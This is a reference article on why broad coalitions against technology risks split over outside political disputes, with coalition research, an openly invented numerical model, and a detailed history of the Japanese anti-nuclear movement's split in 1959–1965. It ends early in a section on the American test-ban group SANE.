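# How technology risk coalitions fracture over outside political conflicts

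## What an issue coalition is and how outside conflicts strain it

An issue coalition is a group of organisations that work together for a shared demand, called the core demand, while each keeps its own identity and other aims. For example, a church federation, a trade union and a physicists' association might campaign together for a ban on nuclear tests. The members may disagree on everything else, from taxes to foreign policy.

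Campaigns against nuclear weapons, landmines and artificial intelligence (AI) have all relied on alliances of this kind, and many had disputes over something other than the technology. An outside conflict is a political dispute that divides a coalition's members but is not part of its core demand, such as a war, a treaty, an election or a quarrel between ideologies. Gensuikyo, the Japanese council against atomic and hydrogen bombs, split in the 1960s over whether Soviet tests deserved the same condemnation as American ones. Fracture here means that a coalition loses its ability to act together. Members may leave, found a rival body, or stay and block one another until the coalition no longer does anything.

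An event coalition forms for a single protest or statement, whereas an enduring coalition has its own staff and rules. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied successful and failed attempts to build event coalitions for the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. Common interests and a common frame (the way a group defines a problem, its cause and its remedy) were necessary but not sufficient. Even for these short-lived alliances, each organisation also had to expect to gain from pooling resources, and had to convince the others that it would keep its promises and help settle the inevitable tensions.

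Maraam Dwidar tracked 1,700 American coalitions working on social, racial and economic justice, and reports in Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences* that about 45% are informal and come together once or a handful of times. These informal coalitions tend to succeed less often than those with settled rules on membership, leadership and decisions.

### Why technology risks attract unlike allies

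When a technology can harm people whatever their politics, very different organisations can oppose it for different reasons. The closest well-studied parallel is the American campaign against adulterated food in the late nineteenth century, which the sociologist Jeffrey Haydu examined in 2012. Western farmers in the Farmers' Alliance saw a threat from Eastern big business. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food caused diseased appetites, which led to drinking. The National Consumers' League argued that women had to act politically on food because they protected the household. The three groups took part in a range of political actions together without having to adopt one another's reasons, and Haydu concluded that their varied interpretations helped to make the coalition broad.

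Issue coalitions are well suited to demands to stop or restrict something, because members can oppose it together without agreeing on what should replace it. In Kansas in 2022, more than 40 organisations, including civil rights groups, healthcare providers and religious groups, campaigned against a constitutional amendment that would have let the legislature ban abortion. They needed to agree on little beyond a "no" vote, and they won by a landslide in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 15 points.

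Because their agreement is so narrow, members have few other shared beliefs to fall back on when a quarrel starts. Dwidar found that diverse coalitions succeed significantly more often than homogeneous ones, but that diversity can also bring more strain and disagreement. A campaign that includes both left and right, or both unions and churches, gains influence but is also more fragile.

### What helps coalitions form, and what helps them last

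In *Social movement coalitions*, the sociologists Van Dyke and Amos (2017) sorted the research on how coalitions form into five factors: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. All five also affect whether a coalition survives, though not always in the same way.

Social ties strongly influence who joins a coalition. A bridge builder, someone with trusted ties to several member organisations, can carry a proposal from one to another and vouch for it. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations never joined them, partly because nobody inside those organisations had the connections to argue the strikers' case. Once a coalition exists, bridge builders settle quarrels, because they can guess what each side will tolerate. A coalition between activists in Northern Ireland and their American supporters in the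 1960s eventually collapsed, partly because the Americans sometimes learned of their partners' protests from the newspaper.

Groups with several aims join coalitions more readily than single-issue groups. A division of labour or professional leadership also helps, because it frees someone to attend meetings. But groups with several aims are also more likely to have taken a public position on a war or an election, so the groups that a campaign against a technology can recruit most easily probably bring the most outside conflicts with them.

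Findings conflict on whether coalition members need to share an ideology. A 2010 meta-analysis by Van Dyke and Holly McCammon identified ideological agreement as a critical condition for forming a coalition, sometimes sufficient by itself, but Haydu's food reformers managed without it. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that the difference depends on how closely members work together. A loose ideological fit can be enough for an ad hoc or casual alliance, but members who attend the same meetings and plan joint events need more in common. They cite a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands whose disputes over strategy and framing hampered its efforts to mobilise people. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Long-term advocacy coalitions share core policy beliefs, while short-lived "coalitions of convenience", which form against a specific threat and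 then disband, may not need to.

This creates a trade-off, because Dwidar's evidence favours coalitions with durable structures, and those need the most agreement among their members. A campaign that starts as a joint letter and grows into an organisation with an office needs more agreement than it did at the start.

Political threats and opportunities push groups together. Threats can even override older divisions, as when efforts to close abortion clinics in Cleveland united feminist chapters that had earlier split along class lines. Coalitions can also break up when a threat disappears. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many Democrats in it had seen the Republican leadership as the source of the problem.

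The last factor is resources, which attract members but also limit how much they can take part. In a companion review, ORS Impact (2025) found that groups wanted to collaborate if it gave them access to money, information or political contacts. But joint work takes money and time, which poor organisations may lack. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years with the help of staff and communications supplied by unions. The decline of that support was an integral part of the network's collapse, along with ideological differences and failures of communication.

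A coalition's survival also depends on things that develop only after members have worked together, such as trust and commitment to the coalition. In the Wisconsin case, years of contact had led the partners to support action on issues where they had previously taken no stand. An interfaith coalition lasted partly because its grassroots supporters could question anyone who acted in its name. But some coalitions have broken up despite plenty of contact between members.

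Van Dyke and Amos call for more research on how a coalition's structure affects how long it lasts, and they note that surprisingly few scholars have studied right-wing coalitions. Claims about what holds a left-right alliance together therefore rely mostly on evidence from the left.

### How a dormant disagreement becomes a reason to leave

Members of a broad coalition disagree about many things from the start, so disagreement alone cannot explain why a coalition fractures when it does. Much of the explanation is salience, which is how much an issue matters to members and the public at a given moment. A change in the social environment can make an old disagreement so salient that members can no longer work around it.

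Van Dyke and Amos take their example from a 2014 study by the sociologist Kelsy Kretschmer. Feminists for Life, an American group founded in Ohio in the early 1970s, opposed abortion but supported most of the rest of the feminist programme. It had worked with feminist organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW) on the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, and on campaigns against sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organisations seldom discussed abortion in the early 1970s. The issue became prominent after the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and Feminists for Life had more and more trouble finding partners, even though its view of abortion had not changed.

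*Women's Rights on the Right*, by the legal historian Mary Ziegler, recounts that delegates at NOW's 1974 national conference passed a resolution calling all antiabortion activists "determined opponents of women's rights". Meanwhile, opponents of the feminists were deliberately drawing attention to abortion. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, had at first attacked it for its effect on homemakers and divorce law, but by 1974 she was telling her newsletter's readers that the amendment meant abortion. Paul Weyrich, a conservative organiser, chose abortion as a wedge issue that could bring socially conservative Democrats over to the Republicans. By 1977 the largest antiabortion organisation had voted to oppose the amendment, and Feminists for Life no longer had a place on either side.

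An outside conflict can become salient suddenly, as one did for American peace groups after the attacks of September 2001, or rivals can make it salient over years because they see that it will split their opponents.

The episode also shows that members may disagree about whether a conflict is "outside". Sarah Weddington, who had argued for abortion rights in *Roe* and went on to lead a national abortion-rights organisation, held that women could not use the opportunities the amendment guaranteed unless they controlled their fertility. On that view, staying quiet about abortion to preserve a wider alliance would have undermined the core demand. Feminists for Life thought that opposition to abortion followed from feminism. Neither side regarded abortion as a distraction, so an appeal to "stick to the subject" would not have resolved their disagreement.

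Groups on opposite sides of a highly salient conflict could still cooperate, however. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer did not discriminate by sex when it left pregnancy out of disability coverage. American Citizens Concerned for Life, an antiabortion group, then lobbied for a law to reverse the ruling alongside a coalition that included NOW and the American Civil Liberties Union. The feminists called pregnancy the root of workplace discrimination in general, while the antiabortion group stressed that women afraid for their jobs would feel forced to have abortions. When legislators proposed amendments to exempt employers from covering abortion, the antiabortion group declared that it would support the bill with or without them. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act passed in 1978. The partners remained separate organisations and worked together on a single bill, and the antiabortion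 group did not make the abortion dispute a condition of its support. The alliance did not last. American Citizens Concerned for Life lost influence as the antiabortion movement drew closer to the conservative New Right, and by the mid-1980s the group had ceased to function.

### The rules a coalition can adopt

A membership rule sets out what an organisation must accept to belong to a coalition. In the simplest case, that is only the core demand. When an outside conflict threatens, the coalition can add to the rule in several ways.

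A neutrality rule commits the coalition to taking no position on a named outside conflict. Its defenders want to keep every supporter of the core demand. Its critics answer that some conflicts are too grave for silence, or that the coalition will lose credibility by staying silent. An exclusion rule bars people or groups for their views on the outside conflict or their ties to it, which protects the coalition from association with them but gives up their help. A separate committee lets willing members act on the outside conflict without using the coalition's name. The lightest arrangement lets members speak in their own names and reserves the coalition's name for the core demand.

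How a coalition makes decisions also matters. Dwidar lists unanimity, simple majority, a two-thirds majority, and decision by a delegate who must stay within what each partner can tolerate. Unanimity lets one member block any statement, while majority voting can put members' names on statements they reject. Dwidar found no single right procedure, but found that coalitions tend to break up when they are vague about who belongs and how to decide. Participants in the Global Health Technologies Coalition, whose members' priorities drifted apart as it grew, similarly recommended agreeing early on founding principles and using an application process that holds new members to them.

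### A worked example

A small model makes the interaction of salience and rules easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A coalition has five member organisations, whose positions on an outside conflict are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each values membership at 0.6 and leaves when the salience of the conflict, multiplied by the distance between its position and the coalition's, exceeds that value. The coalition can stay silent, which for now counts as position 0, or issue a statement at +1.

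| Coalition's choice | Who stays at salience 0.5 | Who stays at salience 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | all five | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Statement at +1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Silence, with members free to speak in their own names | all five | all five |

Under silence, the member at −1 has a distance of 1, so at salience 0.5 its strain is 0.5 and it stays, while at salience 1 its strain is 1 and it leaves. The statement at +1 doubles its distance to 2, and it leaves even at salience 0.5. The last row is based on the assumption that freedom to speak halves the distance a member feels, since its own supporters can hear where it stands. That raises the salience at which the outer members leave from 0.6 to 1.2.

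A coalition that stays silent on an outside conflict its members care strongly about loses the most committed members on both sides and keeps the moderates. If it instead issues a statement taking a side, it loses everyone on the other side. The remaining members may be energetic and united, but the coalition no longer includes both sides.

The model's weakest assumption is that silence counts as 0. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants, which found that people often take a refusal to choose sides for hidden opposition. In one, 301 participants read about a public figure who declined to take a position on abortion, kneeling during the national anthem or Confederate statues, then guessed the figure's real belief on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when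 the figure faced a liberal audience and −0.89 when the audience was conservative, so participants tended to assume that the figure disagreed with the audience.

That is a shift of about a third of the way to the far end of the scale. Suppose each of the four members with a view sees a silent coalition as a third of the way towards the opposite camp. The two outer members now leave at salience 0.5. At salience 1 only the member at 0 remains, whereas the statement at +1 would have kept two, so silence is now the worse of the first two choices instead of the better.

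Silver and Shaw tested reactions to individuals, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to coalitions. Participants distrusted neutrality less when it looked genuine. Their trust in a candidate who would not take sides averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, but 5.02 when they also learned that she had always been privately neutral. A coalition can similarly point to its members' public disagreement as a reason for its silence.

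Saying "we are neutral" may also differ from saying nothing. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* describes research by Rachel Ruttan, Katherine DeCelles and Gabrielle Adams in which participants judged professed neutrality as harshly as opposition, but rated a person who opted out of the conversation as favorably as one who agreed with them. A coalition may not be able to opt out for long. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Your Group Stay Neutral on Controversial Topics* argues that once a nonprofit's leaders have considered whether to respond to an issue, either speech or silence amounts to a stance.

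The model also assumes that membership is worth the same 0.6 to everyone, although a rich organisation can usually leave more easily than a poor one, which may depend on the coalition's contacts. It keeps that value fixed when members leave. If each departure instead cut it by 0.1, silence at salience 1 would first lose the two outer members, which would lower the value to 0.4. The members at ±0.5, who feel a strain of 0.5, would then leave too, and only one organisation would remain. Positions never move in the model, whereas the Wisconsin unions and environmentalists did come closer over the years. The model also counts only departures, so it would miss the damage to a coalition whose five members all stay but can no longer agree on a press release.

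## Japan's movement against nuclear bombs, 1954–1965

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout contaminated a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, although it was outside the danger zone the US government had declared. Its chief radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of radiation sickness in September. *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (Nishimoto 1995) credits Tokyo housewives and fishmongers with starting the petition that followed. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang 2023) gives a total of more than 35 million signatures, in a country of about 90 million people. Gensuikyo's figure is more than 32 million.

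The petition was nonpartisan. Its organisers in Tokyo's Suginami ward appealed to the whole nation and avoided attacking the Japanese government or the American forces. The secretary of their council said that, of all the parties, the conservative Liberal Party and the Japanese Communist Party had worked hardest for it. More than half of the signatures came through the prefectures, with the help of local assemblies, the women's federation Chifuren and the youth federation Nisseikyo.

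The first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs opened in Hiroshima in August 1955 with a congratulatory speech by the prime minister, Ichiro Hatoyama. Gensuikyo was founded on 19 September. Its core demand was a ban on nuclear weapons, but relief for survivors of the two atomic bombings, known as hibakusha, became a second aim after their accounts moved the conference delegates. In August 1956 the survivors' associations formed a national confederation, Nihon Hidankyo, which joined Gensuikyo that autumn (Naono 2023, *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions*).

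### Breadth or a firm line

Members argued from the beginning about how much they had to agree on besides opposing nuclear bombs. Koike and Wang describe the dispute as one between *haba* (breadth) and *suji* (line). *Haba* meant keeping the campaign humanitarian so that anyone could join. *Suji* meant giving it a consistent political position, which in practice was opposition to the United States and the Japanese governments allied with it.

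Heiichi Fujii, the first director general of Hidankyo, saw the movement split into three camps after the 1955 conference. One put banning the bomb first, one campaigned against American bases, and one wanted relief for survivors. Supporters of suji thought the three could unite because they faced the same opponents in Washington and Tokyo.

Supporters of haba could point out that petitions from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and many local assemblies had led to a law in April 1957 that gave survivors medical care. Many of the local politicians behind those petitions were anti-communist. When city council chairs drafted a joint declaration in 1956, they removed a passage saying that Gensuikyo, the unions and the World Peace Council, an international body aligned with the Soviet Union, had driven the movement. They did not want the public to think that the left was leading them.

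The case for suji rested on more than party interest. Nakako Kubo, who led the survivors' association in Ehime prefecture, argued that the bombing resulted from a war the state had pursued, and that survivors could not expect help from a government that was pushing for nuclear arms. If Kubo was right, opposing the government was part of the movement's core demand. But the Communists also stood to gain influence from a political campaign. Koike and Wang, who blame the Communists for most of what went wrong, write that by 1958 the party controlled Gensuikyo's executive office through the Japan Peace Committee.

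Gensuikyo took up a growing list of causes. Juro Ikeyama had helped run a 1,000-kilometre peace march from Hiroshima to Tokyo in 1958. Mayors and women's groups came out to meet the marchers. He left Gensuikyo's staff in 1960, partly because it had adopted slogans unrelated to the bomb, such as opposition to the government's rating system for schoolteachers (Okahata, 1995, *Split in the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs II*).

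### The Security Treaty and the departure of the conservatives

The first outside conflict that made members leave was over the US–Japan Security Treaty, which Japan relied on for American protection. In December 1958 Gensuikyo came out against the revision of the treaty that the government was negotiating. In March 1959 it became an executive body of the national alliance to stop the revision, whose main supporters were the Japan Socialist Party, the Communists and the trade union federation Sohyo.

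Opponents of the treaty argued that stopping it would obstruct Japanese nuclear armament and help ensure that nobody became a hibakusha again. Masaharu Hatanaka, an executive director of Gensuikyo, said that the movement had to take up political issues to be more meaningful. Iku Nakamura of Chifuren wanted the treaty off the agenda of the 1959 World Conference because most women in the federation did not yet know much about it. Ichiro Moritaki, a survivor and a leader of both Hidankyo and the Hiroshima chapter of Gensuikyo, feared that a fight between conservatives and progressives would make it harder to help other survivors.

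Hiroshima's branch of Chifuren had more than 400,000 members, and some of its officers also sat on the women's section of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. After an intense debate, the branch decided to attend the conference but stay strictly neutral. Neutrality kept the branch together but did not stop foreign delegates, unions and peace groups from attacking the treaty at the meeting.

The Liberal Democrats then turned against Gensuikyo. On 9 July 1959 the Hiroshima prefectural assembly, which they dominated, voted to eliminate its subsidy for the conference. The party's national leaders backed the decision and called for ending subsidies to every local chapter, and the cabinet agreed. The party denounced a "fake peace movement" and spoke of building a "second Gensuikyo". Some municipalities outside Hiroshima followed the assembly's example, while others declared their support for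 the conference. It drew 20,000 people, more than any before it. Right-wing groups came to Hiroshima and injured many participants. Six delegates from the United States, Britain and West Germany withdrew because the conference's statement ignored Chinese nuclear armament.

Conservatives drifted away from the movement after it moved left, but their leaders also used public money to weaken it and courted atomic bomb survivors. That October, the Hiroshima and Nagasaki assemblies and the local Liberal Democrats launched a support council for survivors, which soon declared that hibakusha "should not be dragged into political struggles".

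Their departure pushed Gensuikyo further left. In 1960 the World Conference's declarations began to condemn "American imperialism". On 15 November 1961 the centrist, anti-communist Democratic Socialist Party and the union federation that supported it, the All Japan Labor Union Conference, led the founding of a rival organization, the National Council for Peace and Against Nuclear Weapons (Kakkin). Its principles were opposition to nuclear armament in any country, freedom from political interference, and humanitarianism.

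Okahata (1995) writes in *Split in the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs I*, a history in the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun, that members of the Socialist Party left to found Kakkin. This is almost certainly a mistake for the Democratic Socialists. Naono and Koike and Wang both name the Democratic Socialists, and Okahata's own account shows that the Socialists were still fighting for control of Gensuikyo in 1963. In the same newspaper in 2024, Shimotaka's *Nihon Hidankyo's path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 3* lists supporters of the Liberal Democrats and the Democratic Socialists as the first to leave.

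### The Soviet tests and the "any nation" rule

Socialists and Communists had opposed the Security Treaty together, but they disagreed about Soviet bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in the autumn of 1958. In August 1961 the seventh World Conference resolved that any government that resumed testing would be an "enemy of peace and humanity", probably with the United States in mind. On 14 August, after the conference closed, the Socialist Party, Sohyo, Chifuren and Nisseikyo issued a joint statement of no confidence in part of Gensuikyo's executive committee. Gensuikyo's members were still divided over the statement when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing.

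Under its own resolution, Gensuikyo should have protested the Soviet tests at once. But some of its leaders regarded the Soviet Union as a force for peace, and its 2 September statement expressed "strong opposition" while alluding to international pressures that might have forced Moscow to test. The Communist Party supported the tests, and some Gensuikyo executives openly did the same. By contrast, when President Kennedy announced American underground tests a few days later, the Japanese government gave Washington the same protest note it had given the Soviet Union, according to Sakamoto's *Reselecting Nuclear Policy* (2017).

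The Communists argued that a socialist country testing in self-defence should not be put in the same category as an imperialist one. The Socialists and Sohyo wanted the movement to oppose nuclear tests "by any nation". At the eighth World Conference in August 1962, their delegates called for a protest against the Soviet tests. When they failed to get one, they walked out, and Gensuikyo came to a virtual standstill.

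On 21 February 1963 the movement's leadership, in which the Socialist side had a majority, issued a statement that made opposition to nuclear tests by any country a goal of the movement. Thirteen member and affiliated organisations supported the statement, but the Communist Party rejected it and attacked the Socialists and Sohyo by name. The next week's board meeting ended in uproar, the directors resigned together, and the rally planned for the anniversary of the Bikini test never took place.

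Makoto Kitanishi, a political scientist, was one of the leaders of the Hiroshima chapter. In Nishimoto's *Turmoil in movement*, an interview published in 2013, he recalled that the majority had also resolved to bar from membership anyone who opposed the principle. Naono describes the decision only as a statement of goals. The evidence for the membership rule is therefore Kitanishi's memory fifty years later, and he disliked the rule.

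Supporters thought the rule only spelled out the movement's core demand. The movement had begun because an American test poisoned fishermen, and a Soviet test also spread fallout. In 1961 its conference had promised to condemn whichever government tested next. A campaign that excused one side's tests would have looked to the public like a campaign against the other side, and Koike and Wang argue that this is what happened. The rule also differed from the one the American test-ban group SANE had adopted in 1960 against Communists as such, because a Japanese Communist who opposed Soviet tests could have stayed.

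Kitanishi called the rule an "exclusion theory". On this view, a people's movement had room for several opinions about who was to blame for the arms race, and members who wanted to abolish every bomb could still disagree about whether a particular test was defensive. The Socialist Party also had its own reason to support the rule. It had long been reluctant to enter a united front with the Communists, and a rule that no loyal Communist could accept would prevent one.

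The rule's supporters had the better argument on substance, since whether a government may test bombs is hardly an outside conflict for a movement that exists to ban them. The Communists wanted an exemption because of the Cold War. But the rule came eight years after the founding, by majority vote, in a body that had relied on general agreement. It was aimed at members who were organised enough to fight back, and the majority could not enforce it.

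### Hiroshima, August 1963

With the national office paralysed, the local chapters tried to save the ninth World Conference. The chapter in Yamaguchi prefecture, where the Socialists and Communists still got on, joined Hiroshima's in calling together representatives from around the country, who agreed to hold the conference on their own if they had to. On 24 May Moritaki told the national leaders in Tokyo that it would go ahead "because we must". Ryoichi Yasutsune, the director of Sohyo's political division, called it arrogant to think that local action could move Tokyo, and pointed out that Sohyo could order its prefectural branches, on which the chapters depended, to withdraw.

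After more negotiation the two parties and Sohyo agreed to rebuild Gensuikyo, and on 21 June the board approved the conference. The agreement did not settle the quarrel over Soviet tests, and within weeks another began over the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled the treaty at the end of July. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

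The Socialists welcomed the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a product of the movement's own work. The Communists took a position close to that of China, which was by now at odds with Moscow, and said that a ban that still allowed underground tests was an illusion. Moritaki and the mayor of Hiroshima, Shinzo Hamai, thought the treaty was a first step towards a total ban. In his Peace Declaration of 6 August 1963, Hamai granted that it left fundamental problems unsettled but attached great significance to it. Kitanishi wavered, and saw sense in the Chinese complaint that the treaty gave three countries a nuclear monopoly.

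The charge of exclusion is stronger here. Someone who opposed all tests by any nation could distrust the treaty because it permitted some. Yet Kitanishi recalled in Nishimoto (2013), *Schism*, that Sohyo's members on the committee wanted to make praise for the treaty another principle of the movement.

On 4 August, the deadlocked board gave the Hiroshima chapter a free hand to run the conference. Kitanishi suspected that the Socialists had proposed this because they expected Hiroshima to favour them. Both sides then raced to bring in supporters, and the Communists brought far more. The Socialists and Sohyo feared losing control of the proceedings and asked for a single one-day rally without the separate working meetings. Mitsuru Ito, the chapter's secretary general, refused. Shortly before the conference opened on the evening of 5 August, the Socialists and Sohyo decided to boycott it and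 did not tell their hosts.

About 60 students occupied the space in front of the cenotaph for the bomb's victims, shouting that a conference unable to oppose nuclear tests should close, until the police carried them off. The Sohyo members who were supposed to guard the site had gone. Moritaki read a keynote report that praised the treaty and now opposed "any kind of nuclear test of any nation", wording that was a difficult compromise. Some of the crowd walked out and others booed. Akihiro Takahashi, who spoke for the survivors, had planned to oppose testing by any nation, but executives had the speech changed until it was, in Takahashi's words, "extremely empty".

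In the early hours of 6 August the Hiroshima chapter handed authority back to the national body, and the conference became a Communist event. In his draft of the closing resolution, Kitanishi asked members to keep discussing their differences patiently. He then went home with a fever, and others rewrote the draft as an attack on American imperialism. The same day, 7,000 supporters of the Socialists and Sohyo held their own rally in the city.

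The Japan Congress against A- and H-Bombs, or Gensuikin, grew out of that rally and was founded on 1 February 1965. By Gensuikin's own account (2015), its founders pledged to oppose the nuclear tests of every country. Chifuren and Nisseikyo had left Gensuikyo in April 1964, and the Communists kept the Gensuikyo name.

### Why the chapters could not save it

The chapters had goodwill and local ties but few people under their own command. Most of the crowd, the guards and the local activists answered to a party or a union, as Yasutsune had said in May. Ito later admitted to an "overly optimistic outlook" in believing that holding the conference in Hiroshima would be enough to resolve the political differences. The chapters' authority also ended after the opening session, so whoever controlled the national body would control the resolutions.

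Gensuikyo's voting and finances made the conflict worse. It usually gave large organisations and individuals an equal say, and its money came almost entirely from fees for attending the World Conference. This suited a grassroots campaign, but not unions with large memberships. Kitanishi remembered a union leader in Hiroshima announcing, "I am here representing 120,000 union members", though the leader's opinion carried no more weight than an academic's.

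This left the coalition with two competing majorities. The Socialist side could win a vote on the board, as it did in February 1963, and the Communists could fill the conference, as they did that August. The conference passed the resolutions and brought in the money, and the loss of local subsidies after 1959 had probably made it even more important. Because each side expected to win in one forum, neither had much reason to accept defeat in the other. Weighted votes might have kept Sohyo in the coalition, but they might equally have driven the Communists out two years earlier.

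### The survivors' organisations

Hidankyo faced the same disputes with less money. In the 1957 financial year it received 1.09 million yen from Gensuikyo's relief funds and only 2,600 yen in membership fees. In May 1962 a rival survivors' council, Zenhikyo, was founded with a Liberal Democratic city politician as its chair. The Oita association left Hidankyo for the rival camp that September. By the end of 1963, Zenhikyo had received 4.67 million yen from Kakkin.

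Others stayed and demanded that Hidankyo leave Gensuikyo. Party loyalty explains some of this, but Naono found that local history also mattered. The Iwate and Fukuoka associations, which opposed leaving until the end, existed largely because of help from local Gensuikyo chapters, while the Kyoto association, which wanted to leave early, had received no such help.

Moritaki, who chaired Hidankyo, had the trust of many members and tried to hold it together, but he could no longer mediate once he helped found a new movement. In June 1964 Gensuikyo expelled him from its representative committee and froze the rest of Hidankyo's budget. That same month, supporters of the local Gensuikyo set up a second Hiroshima survivors' confederation under the same name as Moritaki's. Including the conservative city council of survivors, Hiroshima now had three survivors' organisations.

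Hidankyo had always decided by consensus. On 28 February 1965, after more than five hours of argument, its board voted on whether to hold a vote, then voted to leave Gensuikyo. Moritaki defended the decision as neutral, but critics pointed out that he had become a representative member of Gensuikin four weeks earlier. The board did not meet again for over a year.

Hidankyo recovered in June 1966. Members elected their chair by ballot for the first time, and Moritaki beat Hachiro Osasa, a Gensuikyo director from Nagasaki, by 26 votes to 16. The losers accepted the result. Hidankyo also deleted two positions that Gensuikyo's supporters objected to, its opposition to testing "by any nation" and its support for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It then concentrated on a relief law, which had such wide support that even Oita had joined the lobbying after leaving Hidankyo.

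Hidankyo survived by dropping the words that Gensuikyo had split over. This was easier for survivors because they had a second demand to fall back on. An organisation whose only purpose was to ban the bomb could hardly have stayed silent about one side's bombs. Hidankyo kept campaigning against nuclear weapons, mostly through survivors' testimony. *Nihon Hidankyo's path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 1* (Shimotaka and Morita, 2024) describes it as the only nationwide survivors' organisation just before its 2024 Nobel award.

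The movement also lost individual survivors because of the split. Yoshiko Takano, who had testified at the early conferences, took neither side. In *Movement splits over ideology* (Nishimoto, 2006), she says she found it "intolerable" that others had used survivors' appeals for their own purposes, and describes leaving the movement and then refusing interviews. She made no public remarks for about forty years.

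### Reunions and further splits

Gensuikyo and Gensuikin spent the next decade disputing which was the legitimate movement. Ikeyama, by now at Gensuikin, thought a merger impossible and proposed that the two keep their own policies and cooperate on shared tasks. Yoshikiyo Yoshida, at Gensuikyo, wanted unity. On 19 May 1977 Moritaki and Nobuo Kusano, the heads of the two bodies, agreed to merge by the end of the year. Moritaki had persuaded Kusano to reject every use of nuclear energy, including nuclear power, but the final text rejected only nuclear weapons.

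Gensuikyo and Gensuikin held joint conferences from 1977 to 1985 but never merged. The people with the best contacts across the divide were among the first to lose their positions. Ikeyama resigned in 1977 after being shut out of the merger talks. In 1984 Gensuikyo dismissed Yoshida for helping "the enemy", meaning Sohyo and Gensuikin, and Kusano resigned under threat of a censure motion.

Nuclear power, which the 1977 text had set aside, later split a different partnership. It had not been divisive in 1955, when the first World Conference called for nuclear power to serve human well-being, as Kaneko recalls in *80th Anniversary of the Atomic Bombing and the Problem of Nuclear Power*. From 2005 Gensuikin and Kakkin sponsored an annual Hiroshima rally with the Japanese Trade Union Confederation, even though Gensuikin opposed nuclear power and Kakkin's members included unions at electricity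 companies. The 2011 Fukushima reactor accident made this difference more prominent. At the 2012 rally a Gensuikin speaker said that nuclear power and human beings could not coexist, and in 2013 the three groups held separate events.

Each side had a reasonable case. Kakkin's Hiroshima chair, Katsuyuki Shimada, said that joint work had to be limited to abolishing nuclear weapons and supporting survivors. Some survivors and others close to the issue replied that nobody could ignore Fukushima and still say "No More Hibakushas" (Fujimura and Nozaki, 2013, *Split in peace groups, over nuclear energy, leads to three separate rallies*). They were concerned with radiation from reactors as well as bombs.

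Hiroshima's two survivors' confederations, which share a name, have worked together since 1974 through an umbrella alliance that presents joint demands to the prime minister on the anniversary of the bombing. But they hold separate sit-ins against nuclear tests, one with Gensuikin and the other with Gensuikyo. Leaders of both movements' Hiroshima chapters told Shimotaka that they preferred cooperating where they could to merging, which is close to what Ikeyama proposed in the 1970s.

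### Japan and the 2017 prohibition treaty

Koike and Wang see much greater harm. Japan has not signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a United Nations conference adopted in 2017. Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor from Hiroshima, was a leading figure in ICAN, the international campaign for the treaty, but Koike and Wang write that Gensuikyo and the Japanese movement were "almost uninvolved". They trace this to the victory of suji over haba. In their account, the wider public lost interest once the Communists dominated Gensuikyo and would not oppose all tests, and no broad movement remained to press the government. They cite a 1975 newspaper poll in which 83% of respondents said that the memory of the atomic bomb could not or would not fade, but 50% had no interest in the movement against it and 41% did.

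The poll is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because it was taken twelve years after the split and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Koike and Wang also acknowledge that Japan benefited from American nuclear protection, which would have given any government a reason to stay out of the treaty, however united the campaigners were. Japan was already relying on that protection in the 1950s, when the movement was at its broadest.

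"Almost uninvolved" also seems too strong. *Nuclear abolition conferences show divisions between anti-nuclear groups* (Fujimura 2014) reported that Gensuikyo collected 4.1 million signatures over three years for negotiations on a convention banning nuclear weapons, although Gensuikin was meanwhile holding its own world conference, mainly about nuclear energy. Naono writes that survivors' testimony, much of it gathered by Hidankyo and its local associations, was important to the international case for the treaty. Both Hiroshima confederations have also collected signatures asking Japan to join the treaty, according to *12 days until Hiroshima Summit* (Kobayashi 2023). It is more defensible to say only that after 1963 Japan had several campaigns against the bomb, none of which could again speak for conservatives, Socialists and Communists at once, as the 1954 petition had done.

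## American test-ban campaigners, communism and Vietnam, 1957–1970

Americans organised against nuclear testing three years after the Japanese petition, on a smaller scale. In June 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, brought together 27 people from business, science, labour, literature and the churches in New York. According to Falzone's *SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy* (2012), the group named itself the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, soon known as SANE, and decided to focus on an international test ban. An advertisement in the *New York Times* that November brought in members and money. By mid-1958 SANE had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters, according to Scott's *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)* (2024).

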